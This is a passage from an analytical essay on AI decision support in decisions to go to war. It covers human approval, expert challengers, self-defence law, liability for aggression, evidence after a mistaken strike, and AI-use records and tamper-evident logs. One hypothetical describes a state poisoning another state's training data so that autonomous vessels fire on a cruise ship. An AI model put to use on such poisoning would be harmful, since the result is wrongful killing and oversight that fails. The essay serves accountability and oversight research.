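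Erskine and Davis are more concerned about whether a government learns from its decisions afterwards. In Erskine and Miller's summary of their argument, AI tools that spread gradually through a government could weaken its capacity for institutional learning, which means examining its past conduct and changing its procedures as a result, as Britain tried to do after the Iraq Inquiry. Erskine and Davis warn that a state that loses this capacity will also respond less to criticism from other states, and so become less likely to respect the international rules that restrain the use of force.

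The first part of the argument is easier to support than the last. Staff who have never assessed a crisis without the software may be unable to identify its mistakes, which a review requires. Telfer School of Management's *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed* describes a similar concern from research on organisations in general. If digital systems take over interpreting an organisation's surroundings, its members may no longer be able to recognise automation bias. Like Erskine and Davis's article, this is a warning about what could happen and does not show that it has happened in any government.

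Whether poor learning leads to more wars depends on much besides AI. Governments with excellent records and experienced staff have ignored both their own inquiries and foreign criticism. AI could also help a state learn, for example if the state kept a program's forecasts and compared them with what happened.

### Whether the tools weaken or improve judgement

Besides spotting false warnings, an approver has to decide whether a war is justified. Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that AI will make leaders worse at this decision. He focuses on the just war principle that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. The principle seems well suited to AI because applying it looks like estimating a probability.

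Renic admits that people have a terrible record of predicting whether a war will succeed. Governments have often overestimated their chances and have gone to war out of fear or a desire for revenge, which do not affect software. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as when many in Russia and the West expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022. But Renic doubts that AI would do much better, because "success" means something different in every war. For Ukraine, it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. A model trained on past victories would be comparing outcomes that have little in common, and it would struggle to measure factors like morale and luck.

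Renic is more worried that leaders will stop asking the right questions. Before the 2011 intervention in Libya, a good forecasting system would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but that prediction would not have covered the country's political collapse afterwards. In Vietnam, American leaders relied heavily on statistics and treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress, while neglecting the country's history and culture. Renic thinks leaders need a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that they cannot foresee everything and that some wrongs have no military remedy.

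His examples show that leaders can neglect political questions in favour of military ones that are easier to measure. An AI system that produces a precise probability of victory within seconds could make this more tempting. But neither war involved the kind of AI he is discussing, so the examples cannot show that AI erodes judgement.

The philosopher Karina Vold is more optimistic. According to Erskine and Miller, she argues that AI which supports human thinking without acting by itself could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing and ranking possible courses of action, helping commanders picture how a situation might develop, and making up for human weaknesses such as exhaustion. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, two other members of the Australian project, think that AI could even encourage empathy. They use thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983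 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. In such a crisis, AI might help leaders see that an adversary is acting out of fear and that their own behaviour may have caused that fear.

Narrowing the options is one of the main benefits Vold sees in AI, but in the island case the minister never saw seventeen of the twenty options because of it. A short list helps a tired leader only if somebody can tell her what was left out and why. Wheeler and Holmes's idea faces a similar problem, because a program can suggest that the rival is frightened only if someone asks it to consider this.

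Vold and Renic are both concerned with how using AI can weaken human judgment. In her contribution to Erskine's submission, Vold warns that even tools that only assist can weaken their users' moral and cognitive abilities and undermine responsibility. She wants continual monitoring, because people may come to depend on a tool so much that a change in it disrupts their own thinking. Renic proposes virtual reality exercises that speed up or slow down a decision to find the point at which people stop reasoning about ethics or lose the ability to override the system.

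Exercises like these could provide the evidence that both arguments lack. Two groups of officials could face the same imaginary crisis, with only one group given an AI system's forecast of victory. Observers could record which group asked who would govern the defeated country, or whether negotiations might still work. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* reports that military ethicists are just as divided about AI on the battlefield.

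### Experts and official challengers

Davis, who wrote with Erskine about institutional deference, proposes that governments put "experts in the loop", meaning people who know the subject of the decision, such as high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists. She thinks neither full automation nor putting technicians in the loop is adequate for decisions on war. The experts would be core decision-makers. They would learn the basics of how AI works, and the government would keep training and testing them in their own subject.

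In the island case, an expert on the rival navy would know that a fleet cannot land troops without fuel. She might ask about fuel even if no report on her screen mentioned it. Someone who understood only the software would have less reason to ask. The expert's knowledge gives her a basis for disagreeing with the system.

That basis weakens if everything she has learned about the navy in recent years came through the same filter. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the predictions about Ukraine showed. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest caution about basic technical training too, since a little knowledge may encourage people to defer to the AI. In a democracy, an elected minister usually makes the final decision, so the expert's objection has to reach the minister. Davis's proposal will achieve little if the expert is in a loop three levels below the person who gives the order.

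Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, wants Australia to build a "challenge function" into the part of its defence establishment that compares the country's strength with that of possible adversaries. Staff there would routinely question AI-assisted analysis in normal times, before a crisis makes it difficult. He also recommends training in "futures literacy", the skill of thinking through several possible futures instead of settling on one.

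Appointing an official challenger addresses a weakness in the chain of three approvals. A junior analyst who doubts a warning may fear that saying so will hurt her career, but a challenger would be failing at his job if he never raised a doubt. He would need to see the material the software left out. If he asked the same model to criticise its own assessment, he might repeat its mistakes with more confidence.

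An organisation can grow used to its official sceptic and stop listening. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after failing to foresee the 1973 war, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 still took the country by surprise. Such an office would have little effect unless leaders had to answer its challenges in writing, or at least explain to colleagues why they rejected them.

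Osonde Osoba, who also contributed to the Australian project, describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures for governing AI weaken deterrence, because an adversary sees that the state will take too long to respond. Heng's emphasis on normal times is a partial answer, because before any warning arrives, challengers can test a system, list its common errors and agree on what independent evidence to look for. During the crisis, they would need only to check whether that evidence exists.

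### What an approver must know and be able to do

Stanislav Petrov had some of what an approver needs. When he dismissed the false alarm of 1983, he knew the Soviet satellite warning system was new, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles it reported. Ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed no missiles.

A minister deciding whether to strike needs comparable knowledge. She does not have to understand how the model works internally, but she or her staff should be able to find out:

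- which parts of the advice came from AI, and whether other reports she has received relied on the same system;
- what officials asked the system to do, and what evidence or options the process left out;
- how often it has raised false alarms or missed real threats in tests that resemble the present situation;
- what else she would expect to see if the warning were true, and whether anyone has looked for it without using the system.

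She also needs the power to act on the answers. Somebody with access to the original material must have time to check it and be able to contradict the assessment without being punished. The minister must have a practical alternative to the strike, such as dispersing her ships or contacting the rival government. And she must be able to refuse. If her colleagues would treat any rejection of the system's advice as negligence, she has little control over the decision despite her formal authority.

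Finally, she has to judge for herself whether force is justified. Even a perfectly accurate warning cannot settle how many deaths the island is worth, or whether to give diplomacy another week. If she approves a strike because the system recommended it and cannot give reasons of her own, she has not made the judgment that only a person can make.

A minister who meets these conditions has the knowledge and control that moral responsibility usually requires, so it is fair to blame her if she approves a strike carelessly. If she does not meet them, the government should not cite her signature as proof that a human checked the AI's advice.

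When a nuclear warning would leave only minutes to respond, officials would have to do almost all of this work in peacetime, including testing the system, setting up independent sensors and rehearsing the alternatives. If they cannot give a leader a real chance to detect a false alarm in that time, the important decision is the earlier one to rely on the system, and the people who made it should answer for it too.

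## Law and proof after a wrongful use of force

Suppose the strike on the rival navy's transport ships kills 200 sailors, and it later emerges that no landing was coming. The rival government could demand reparation from the attacking state, and a prosecutor might investigate the prime minister who gave the order. The claim against the state depends mainly on what it did and how carefully it acted, while the case against the prime minister depends on what she knew. Hidden AI affects the two cases differently, and it makes both harder to prove.

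### Whose act it was

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility that lawyers generally treat as stating existing law. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations if the law counts that conduct as the state's own. This includes whatever ministers, soldiers and intelligence officers do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their instructions. The rival government therefore doesn't have to work out whether the integrator, the head of analysis or the prime minister was at fault. They all acted for the same state, so the moral argument that responsibility disappears when many people are involved is weak here.

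Boutin sees a difficulty when machines act without close supervision, because the Commission's articles assume that a state acts through human beings, so there must be human conduct to attribute to it. A supervisor who watches an automated system but cannot influence it has arguably done nothing that caused the harm. Some lawyers think this difficulty is easily resolved, because armed forces are state organs whatever tools they use. Boutin reaches a similar result by pointing to the earlier human decisions to design the system as it is and to deploy it. She thinks a state can be responsible even before anyone uses a system, if it develops or buys one without making sure that it complies with international law.

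Besides making reparation, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again. Someone would have to discover the filter that hid half the evidence before the island state could promise to correct it.

### Whether it was self-defence

An attack can be attributable to a state and still be lawful. The island state would plead self-defence, and *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) sets out what it would have to show. An armed attack must be under way or, for lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence, imminent. Force must be necessary to counter the attack, and its extent and effects must be proportionate to that purpose. For Roscini, an attack is imminent only if it is unavoidable and so close that no time remains to try anything else. A state may not strike to prevent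 an attack that is merely possible. In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius similarly allowed war in defence of life only against a danger that was "immediate and certain".

The prime minister's brief said the navy was "likely to land within weeks". Weeks would leave time for diplomacy or an appeal to the Security Council, so the strike would probably have been unlawful even if the forecast had been right. A software error becomes decisive when the warning, if true, would have justified force, for example a warning that missiles are already in the air.

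Roscini accepts that AI may help states identify incoming attacks. He is much more doubtful about using it to decide whether a response is necessary and proportionate, because these judgements depend so heavily on context that programmers would struggle to code them.

### Three accidents at sea

The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this could mean that a state breaks the law whenever it responds with force to an attack that never happened, however carefully it checked the facts.

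Deeks thinks a less strict rule has more support. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack. Britain, France, Germany and several other governments seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, a lawyer who has studied the question closely, has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state. But he limits this to on-the-spot reactions, with no time to deliberate, so the excuse would be hard to apply to a cabinet that debated a warning for a week.

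Building on his work, Deeks proposes that a state using AI in self-defence must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. Good faith requires the state to believe that force is justified, and objective reasonableness requires that a reasonable state with the same information could have believed it too. She also proposes that, after a mistake, the state that used force should have to prove it met this standard. She tests the idea on three imagined accidents, all involving armed underwater vehicles that can fire without a human decision.

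In the case of the flawed system, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's waters. State A's vehicles misclassify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The training data may have been poor or the tests too weak, and even the developers may be unable to establish what went wrong. If State A took reasonable precautions and the error was an honest and reasonable mistake, State A may not have broken the ban on force, though it may still have to pay for the damage. Deeks adds that a reasonable state would then switch the vehicles off and retest them.

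In the case of the poisoned system, State B secretly corrupts the data that train State A's vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a naval vessel about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory. If State B corrupted the data before State A tested the vehicles, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have revealed the problem. If State B hacked the vehicles after testing, State A might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. State C could answer that anyone who deploys such vehicles accepts the risk of hacking. State B may itself have broken the ban on force if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire. Meanwhile, State C might be about to retaliate against the wrong country. State A would have to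 contact it at once and might need to hand over forensic data about the vehicles, which it can do only if it has kept that data.

In the competitive systems case, State A's vehicles approach State B's and scan them with sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. State A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's vehicles respond with missiles that sink State A's. Neither state had tested its vehicles against another country's unmanned systems. Deeks thinks such an encounter might have been rare enough in 2015 to excuse both sides. Now that several navies operate underwater vehicles, she considers the encounter foreseeable and thinks both states were unreasonable not to prepare for it.

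Deeks would require additional checks before a state lets AI start or directly inform an act of self-defence. The system should reach a very high level of confidence in tests, friendly hackers should try to break into it, and it should be tested against an opposing AI system. If governments think reasonableness does not require these checks, she suggests that they adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does. She calls her conclusions tentative because states have said and done so little on the subject.

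She presumes that a state relying on a decision-support system would face the same test. The ministry in the threshold case would probably fail it, because it had months of peacetime to read a sample of the hidden reports. Its lawyers might reply that a court should consider only the information available when the prime minister decided, and that her brief mentioned no fuel shortage. But the fuel complaint was in the ministry's own database. If "available" meant available to the prime minister, a ministry could improve its legal position by telling its leaders less. It makes more sense to count everything the relevant staff held, since the law already treats their conduct as the state's.

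### Force that nobody intended

An automated system may also cause harm when nobody wanted to use force. A surveillance drone could crash into a village, or defensive software could attack a foreign network. Most commentators think that a state breaks the ban on force only if it meant to use force, and usually only if it meant to use it against the state it hit. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can break the ban without intention or negligence.

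Much of the argument concerns an incident in May 1999, during NATO's intervention in Yugoslavia, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the CIA had reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without correcting it. China condemned the bombing but did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. Other commentators infer from this that the ban does not cover attacks on an unintended victim. Buchan points out that China demanded that NATO take responsibility "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called the bombing a violation of the UN Charter. He admits that they did not name the ban either, so the incident is weak evidence for both sides. Recent government statements about cyber operations give his view stronger support. Australia and New Zealand, for example, count effects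 that were "intended or reasonably expected", which can include effects that nobody intended.

Buchan uses causation to limit which consequences a state must answer for once conduct has been attributed to it. The state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. A state whose surveillance drone crashes on a foreign town in a storm has broken the ban on force if the storm was forecast before launch, but not if the forecast was good and the storm was freakish. Similarly, a hacker's interference excuses the state only if a reasonable state would not have foreseen it. A state that deploys a system without being reasonably confident of how it will behave is responsible for almost anything the system does.

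Buchan's test would often give the same results as Deeks's standard. Under both, a state is responsible for a badly tested system but may be excused by an unprecedented hack. They differ when a state took every reasonable precaution. Buchan imagines a state that plants malicious software in a nuclear facility and designs it to stay there. A technician accidentally releases it onto the internet, and it causes damage in other countries. Under Buchan's test, the state is responsible despite its precautions, because anyone could foresee that such software might escape. Under Deeks's standard, reasonable precautions can mean there was no violation.

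They also draw on different parts of the 1988 record. Deeks cites the governments that seemed to accept the American view, and Buchan cites Iran, which argued that a mistake would have been grossly negligent and just as unlawful. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the case. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

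Either approach could be hard to apply. Suppose tests show that State A's vehicles will wrongly attack in one of every 100,000 encounters with foreign ships, and the fleet has 2,000 encounters a year. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in a year is 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, and over ten years it is about 18 per cent. State A could foresee such an attack without expecting it in any particular year. Buchan's test does not specify how likely a harm must be to count as reasonably expected, and Deeks gives no error rate that a reasonable state may accept. A government will probably have to choose a figure itself before any court can decide, and its records of that choice would become important evidence.

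The disagreement about intention matters less for decision-support systems. In the island case, the prime minister meant to hit the transport ships, so the strike was clearly intentional. But she was mistaken about the reason for it, and the state's case depends on whether the law of self-defence excuses that mistake.

### Whether a leader committed a crime

The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Nazi leaders of "crimes against peace", now called the crime of aggression. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, restricts this crime to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The accused must have planned, prepared, started or carried out an act of aggression whose character, gravity and scale make it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The court has had jurisdiction over the crime since July 2018, but it cannot try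 citizens of countries outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation.

The definition excludes nearly everyone in the threshold case. In the High Command trial of 1948, American judges acquitted every defendant of crimes against peace, including field marshals, because they had carried out policy rather than made it. The Rome Statute applies the same restriction to people who help commit the crime. An integrator who deliberately rigged the filter to start a war would therefore probably not be guilty of aggression, although he might have broken his own country's laws. The leaders who can be guilty of it are the least likely to know what the software did.

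A prosecutor would have to prove that the prime minister knew the facts that made the strike inconsistent with the Charter and the facts that made the violation manifest. Misunderstanding the law is no defence. If she knew that her brief gave only a 30 per cent chance of an attack within six months and thought this was enough to justify a war, her mistake was about the law. If she wrongly believed that the fleet was sailing that night, her mistake was about the facts and could mean that she lacked the knowledge the crime requires. The Rome Statute does not say that a mistake of fact has to be reasonable. The state could therefore be liable for acting on a false warning that reasonable officials would have checked, even if the prime minister is innocent because she sincerely believed it.

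Whether AI wrote the warning affects what a prosecutor can prove about the leader's belief, though it is not part of the definition of the crime. Suppose the program had raised two false alarms that year. Her claim that she was certain of an attack is less credible if her staff told her about them. But if her brief did not mention the program, she had no reason to ask about its record, and the prosecutor loses that evidence. A leader could therefore benefit from arranging not to be told. Some national courts treat deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge, but the Rome Statute has no explicit rule to that effect.

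A leader who wanted a war anyway could also use AI to justify it. Roscini notes that many machine-learning systems can produce different outputs from the same input. An aide could put the same question to such a program ten times and pass on the one answer that predicted an attack. The prime minister might then present a genuine document in her defence. If the aide had deleted the other nine answers, the prosecutor might never learn about them.

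Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with human mistakes in disputing that the weapons create an accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* is a reply to him. His comparison is partly persuasive for the crime of aggression. A prime minister who believed a lying informant could plead the same mistake as one who believed a program, so the defence is not new. But investigators can question an informant, or the officer who recruited him.

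Lawyers have paid more attention to AI in war crimes cases than in aggression cases. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use Israel's AI decision-support systems in Gaza as their main example. Rather than strict liability, they want judges to adapt two existing doctrines: command responsibility, which punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and accessory liability, which punishes people who help commit a crime. Neither doctrine transfers easily to aggression. A minister's subordinates usually cannot commit aggression, so they commit no crime that she could be punished for failing to prevent, and the Rome Statute does not punish people below the top leadership for helping.

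### Proof without a full record

After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA traced the error to particular people, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. An error inside a model may not be traceable to anyone in this way. Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* warns that reliance on algorithms could make it harder to trace violations of the law of war to humans and to assess the evidence investigators collect.

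Sarah Logan, who teaches international relations at the Australian National University, thinks that people who want AI to be accountable are looking for certainty about how a decision was made. In a modern bureaucracy, they expect to find it in documents. The Truman presidential library, for instance, holds more than 500 documents about the decision to bomb Hiroshima, most of them official memoranda. Officials write such papers while they deliberate, and later generations use them to judge what the officials did. An AI system does not produce a record of its reasoning that people can read like a memorandum, so an investigator may find only the conclusion and not how it was reached.

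Logan doesn't think this makes accountability impossible. As Australian National University's *Discussing AI, Automated Systems, and the Future of War Seminar Series* summarises her argument, courts can apportion accountability without absolute certainty and without the usual bureaucratic papers. Her example is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN created in 1993. Its judges had to assess DNA tests and satellite images although they were not experts in either. She identifies three practices that helped them:

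- Corroboration means comparing evidence from independent sources. In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, survivors described mass executions at Srebrenica. Shell casings, tissue residues, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts.
- Contestability means letting the other side attack the evidence. In the trial of Vujadin Popović and others, the defence called its own experts to challenge the DNA identifications. The judges concluded that this challenge had only strengthened their confidence in the results.
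- Authentication means establishing where evidence came from. In the trial of Zdravko Tolimir, the United States supplied satellite images on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had made them. The judges admitted the images because they trusted the source.

An inquiry into the island war could use all three. It could compare the program's warning with intercepted messages and ask whether a competing system would have given the same warning. Experts for each side could question the developers about the training data and tests. Investigators could also check who had held the data and output, and whether anyone had changed them.

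These methods work less well for AI forecasts than for graves. Laboratories can test a DNA method on thousands of people whose identities they already know, but nobody has thousands of known outcomes for testing a program that predicts wars. The tribunal also had military orders and intercepted conversations to work from. The defence could not challenge the methods behind the satellite images, which should worry anyone who hopes to follow the tribunal's example. A court that admitted a secret AI assessment because it trusted the intelligence agency would be accepting the output in dispute. Logan recognises part of this problem, and adds that companies could also invoke trade secrets to limit what a court may examine.

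Digital records could supply some of the missing evidence. *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* argues that digital evidence can help prove a suspect's state of mind as well as the physical act. A message log might show that the prime minister had opened a note about the program's false alarms. But the essay also says that international courts have not fully settled how to admit such material or how to prove that nobody has altered it.

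### What the Iraq Inquiry could find out

The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war shows what investigators can do with a large record made by people. It drew on more than 150,000 government documents and heard from more than 150 witnesses before it reported in July 2016. It was not a court and expressed no view on whether the war was legal. The table covers four of its conclusions and whether the inquiry could have reached them if an AI system had written the main assessments of Iraq's weapons.

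| What the inquiry concluded | What it relied on | If AI had written the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, as Tony Blair's foreword to the September 2002 dossier claimed | The foreword and the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments | Still possible, if the assessment survived |
| MI6 had come to doubt an important source on chemical weapons and failed to tell the prime minister's office that he had been lying | MI6's reports, internal correspondence and witnesses | Possible only if investigators could trace the claim through the summary to the source |
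| There was no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text | Drafts, correspondence and the testimony of the people involved | Unreliable, unless officials had kept their instructions to the program |
| It was unclear on what grounds Blair decided that Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations | Letters between officials, and the lack of any supporting analysis | Little changed, because the judgement was Blair's and he could still give evidence |

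The inquiry could compare what ministers said with their advisers' written advice, and could have done so even if AI had written that advice. Tracing how the assessment was formed would have been harder if AI had been involved. In October 2002, officials noticed that the MI6 source's description of chemical agents in glass containers was unusual and resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. The inquiry could reconstruct who had raised the problem and what MI6 did about it. An AI program might have shortened the report to "production has accelerated" and left out the glass containers, in which case nobody would have had a reason to object.

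*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, describes a wider change in intelligence analysis. Earlier improvements in sensors and computers gave analysts more material, but people still debated its meaning and wrote the assessment. Their debates left evidence, such as a colleague's objection or a crossed-out sentence. Generative AI can now suggest hypotheses, find patterns and construct a narrative. If an analyst receives a finished narrative and sends it on, there may have been no debate to record, so an inquiry may find no such evidence even if every file was saved.

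The conclusion about the prime minister's office, which protected officials from an accusation of tampering, depended on successive drafts and on people who could explain the changes. If a political aide had typed "make the threat clearer" into a program and the ministry had not kept the request, the inquiry would have seen a stronger draft without knowing why it had changed, and could neither have found the aide at fault nor cleared him.

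AI might also have produced new claims for the inquiry to check. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* says such tools would have helped American analysts studying al-Qaida's presence in Iraq by connecting known people to ones they had not yet found. That is plausible, but a program that searches for connections can also suggest false ones. Alleged links between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaida were part of the American case for war, and the 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that the two had worked together on attacks. An inquiry would need to know what analysts had asked the program to look for and how many of its suggestions they had rejected.

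Investigators could learn more from a program than from an official in one respect, because they can run the program again without a lying source's reports. The Joint Intelligence Committee of 2002 can't meet again without them. The ministry must have kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the reports it received. Because the output may vary, investigators should run the model many times with the source's reports and many times without them. If it predicted active weapons production in 90 of 100 runs with the reports and 30 of 100 without them, they would have good evidence that the source's lies had affected its assessment. They still wouldn't know whether the prime minister would have gone to war without that assessment.

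### When inference is fair

Without a complete record, a court may have to infer what happened from the circumstances. The International Court of Justice did this in its first case. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about them because Albania kept a close watch on those waters. The court said that a state that cannot collect evidence in another state's territory may rely more freely on inference, as long as the facts leave no room for reasonable doubt.

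The rival government in the island case is in a similar position, since it cannot search the ministry's servers. If the ministry refuses to say which software it used or how it tested that software, a court could fairly count the refusal against the state, because the state has the evidence and could produce it, in a closed hearing if necessary. A wrong inference would still be unjust, and taxpayers would pay for it, but nobody would go to prison.

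Criminal courts must be more cautious. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, judges could convict on circumstantial evidence only if guilt was the only reasonable conclusion. This rule mattered in the case of General Krstić. The trial judges inferred from the circumstances that he had shared the intention to commit genocide, and sentenced him to 46 years. In 2004 the appeal judges found that the evidence proved only that he knew of others' intention and had allowed them to use his troops. They convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide and reduced the sentence to 35 years. The forensic evidence had established what happened at Srebrenica but could not establish what Krstić intended. A trial for aggression would also have to decide what the accused intended.

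Suppose the prime minister moved warships towards the island a week before the warning arrived, the program had raised two false alarms, and its output is missing from the files. A prosecutor might infer that she had already decided to attack and knew the warning was worthless. But she may have moved the ships because she was afraid, her staff may never have mentioned the false alarms, and a technician may have deleted the output to save space. If this account is reasonable, the court must acquit her. Corroborating evidence, such as an email telling her about the false alarms, could change that by disproving part of her account. A copy of a brief that left them out would support her account.

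How much the missing output should count depends on how often records go missing for innocent reasons. Suppose the other evidence makes it 20 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 4) that the leader knew the warning was false, and that if she knew, there is a 60 per cent chance the output would be missing. If the ministry keeps poor records and loses 30 per cent of such files anyway, the missing file doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a probability of 33 per cent. If it normally loses only 3 per cent, the odds rise twentyfold to 20 to 4, or 83 per cent.

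Even 83 per cent is not proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it would be unfair to use the figure against her at all if someone else had deleted the file without her knowledge. The figure would be a good reason to question the people who had access to the file. In a ministry that often loses its records, the missing file would be much weaker evidence.

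## Inventories, labels and logs that show where AI was used

A court can draw a fair conclusion from a missing file only if it knows how often the ministry loses files. If the ministry kept good records of its software, the court would not have to guess, and the records would also help people who need the information much earlier. The official who decides which systems to allow, the minister who reads a warning and the investigator who examines a mistaken war afterwards all need to know where AI was used, but at different times and in different detail.

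An inventory is a list of the AI systems an organisation has or plans to use, with the purpose of each and the person in charge of it. Senior officials and inspectors can use it to find untested programs before a crisis. In the threshold case, an inventory would have listed the sorting program, but not the reports that the program hid in a particular week.

A label is a short notice on an assessment that states what AI contributed to it. The minister sees the label while she can still ask questions, but it is too short to include the evidence her staff would need to answer them. That evidence is in the log, an automatic record of what people asked a system to do and what it produced. Hardly anyone will read the log in normal times, but after a mistaken strike, investigators could use it to establish that the program hid 50 of 100 reports and to identify who chose the setting that hid them.

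If a brief has no label, the minister doesn't know there is a log her staff can consult. Without an inventory, investigators don't know how many logs should exist and may not notice that one is missing.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of a military system's outputs, its sequence of decisions and its operators' inputs. They argue that a commander who cannot audit a system can only watch it. Their proposal is meant for weapons and command systems, where many important steps happen inside the machine. But before a document reaches a cabinet, a superior may make an important edit in a word processor, which a log of the AI system would not record.

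### A minimal AI-use record

An AI-use record covers both the machine's work and what people did with it. It needs at least six entries: the system and its version, the inputs, the output, the changes people made, the reviewer, and the documents that relied on the result. Suppose the analyst in the threshold case had asked a drafting assistant to summarise the reports on her screen. The record for her assessment might look like this:

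| Field | Entry in record 412 | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Drafting assistant 3.1, running on a commercial model in its February version | Whether an update changed the results, and who else uses the same model |
| Inputs | 50 of the 100 relevant reports received that week. The sorting program chose them at a threshold of 0.7 (record 411). Request: "Summarise the evidence that the fleet is preparing to land" | What the assistant never received, and whether the request favoured one answer |
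| Output | Full text, unedited, including "a landing is likely within weeks" | Whether "likely" was the model's word or the analyst's |
| Human changes | The analyst added "based only on the reports displayed". Her superior deleted this | Who removed the caveat |
| Reviewer | Head of analysis, 9 March. She read eight of the displayed reports and none of the hidden ones | Whether the review could have found the error |
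| Documents that relied on it | Defence assessment 27, the minister's brief of 11 March and a planning paper on strikes | Who needs a warning if the output proves wrong |

The software can fill in the first three rows. People have to complete the rest, and under pressure they will write only "reviewed", so the form should include a question about what the reviewer read. An inspector could also see from this record that the reviewer was the same person who had asked for a shorter queue.

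Entries are added to the last row after the analyst has finished, as other offices use her work. The lack of such links hurt American agencies before the Iraq war. In May 2002 military intelligence warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile weapons laboratories was a fabricator. But it did not withdraw his earlier report, and his claims still reached the national intelligence estimate that October and Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003.

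### Tracing two reports to one source

The same links can show whether two reports share a source. For each report, the minister's staff would open the records it relied on, then the records behind those. If both trails lead to record 411, the two agencies worked from one program's selection of evidence. If both lead to the same summary and neither agency added anything, the second report should not raise the minister's estimate at all, as in the earlier calculation with two reports.

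Sometimes two agencies' trails lead to different documents but include the same version of the same model. The model may then have misread those documents in the same way, and both agencies may have repeated its mistake. To reveal this, the record has to name the underlying model as well as the product. If a company adapted its model from another, the record should also name the original, since the adapted version may make the same mistakes.

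The links do not show how much a second report adds. If one agency had its own intercepted message, someone still has to judge whether that message would have been convincing without the summary. The method also fails if the agencies identify models in different ways or if one keeps no records. A report with no AI-use record may be a purely human assessment, or its author may not have declared the software.

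### Logs that reveal tampering

Officials who fear an inquiry may want to change a log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it cannot prevent them. For each entry, software calculates a short code called a hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing an early entry therefore changes every hash that follows.

A toy version shows how this works. Let each entry be a number. To get its hash, triple the previous hash, add the entry, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. For the entries 12, 45 and 30:

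- The first hash is 12, because there is no earlier hash to triple.
- The second is 3 × 12 + 45 = 81.
- The third is 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, which leaves a remainder of 79.

If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the hashes become 13, 84 and 88. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 79, can see that the log has changed. Someone could easily cheat this toy version by changing two entries so that the effects cancel out. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

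An official who controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. The ministry therefore has to give the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as an inspector or a court. Surety, an American company, has published such hashes in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* since 1995. A hash does not disclose the text behind it, but a short and predictable entry needs random characters added so that an outsider cannot guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

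Secret services can also arrange the hashes in a tree, joining them in pairs until one remains at the top. An inspector who receives a record and ten hashes can then confirm that the record belongs to a log of 1,024 entries. She doesn't have to see the other 1,023, some of which she may not be cleared to read.

This would help in the case of the technician who deleted a file to save space. The file's hash would remain in the log, so a court would know that the output had existed and when somebody recorded it. But the log cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, and it would not include a conversation on a private telephone.

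### American rules for analysts

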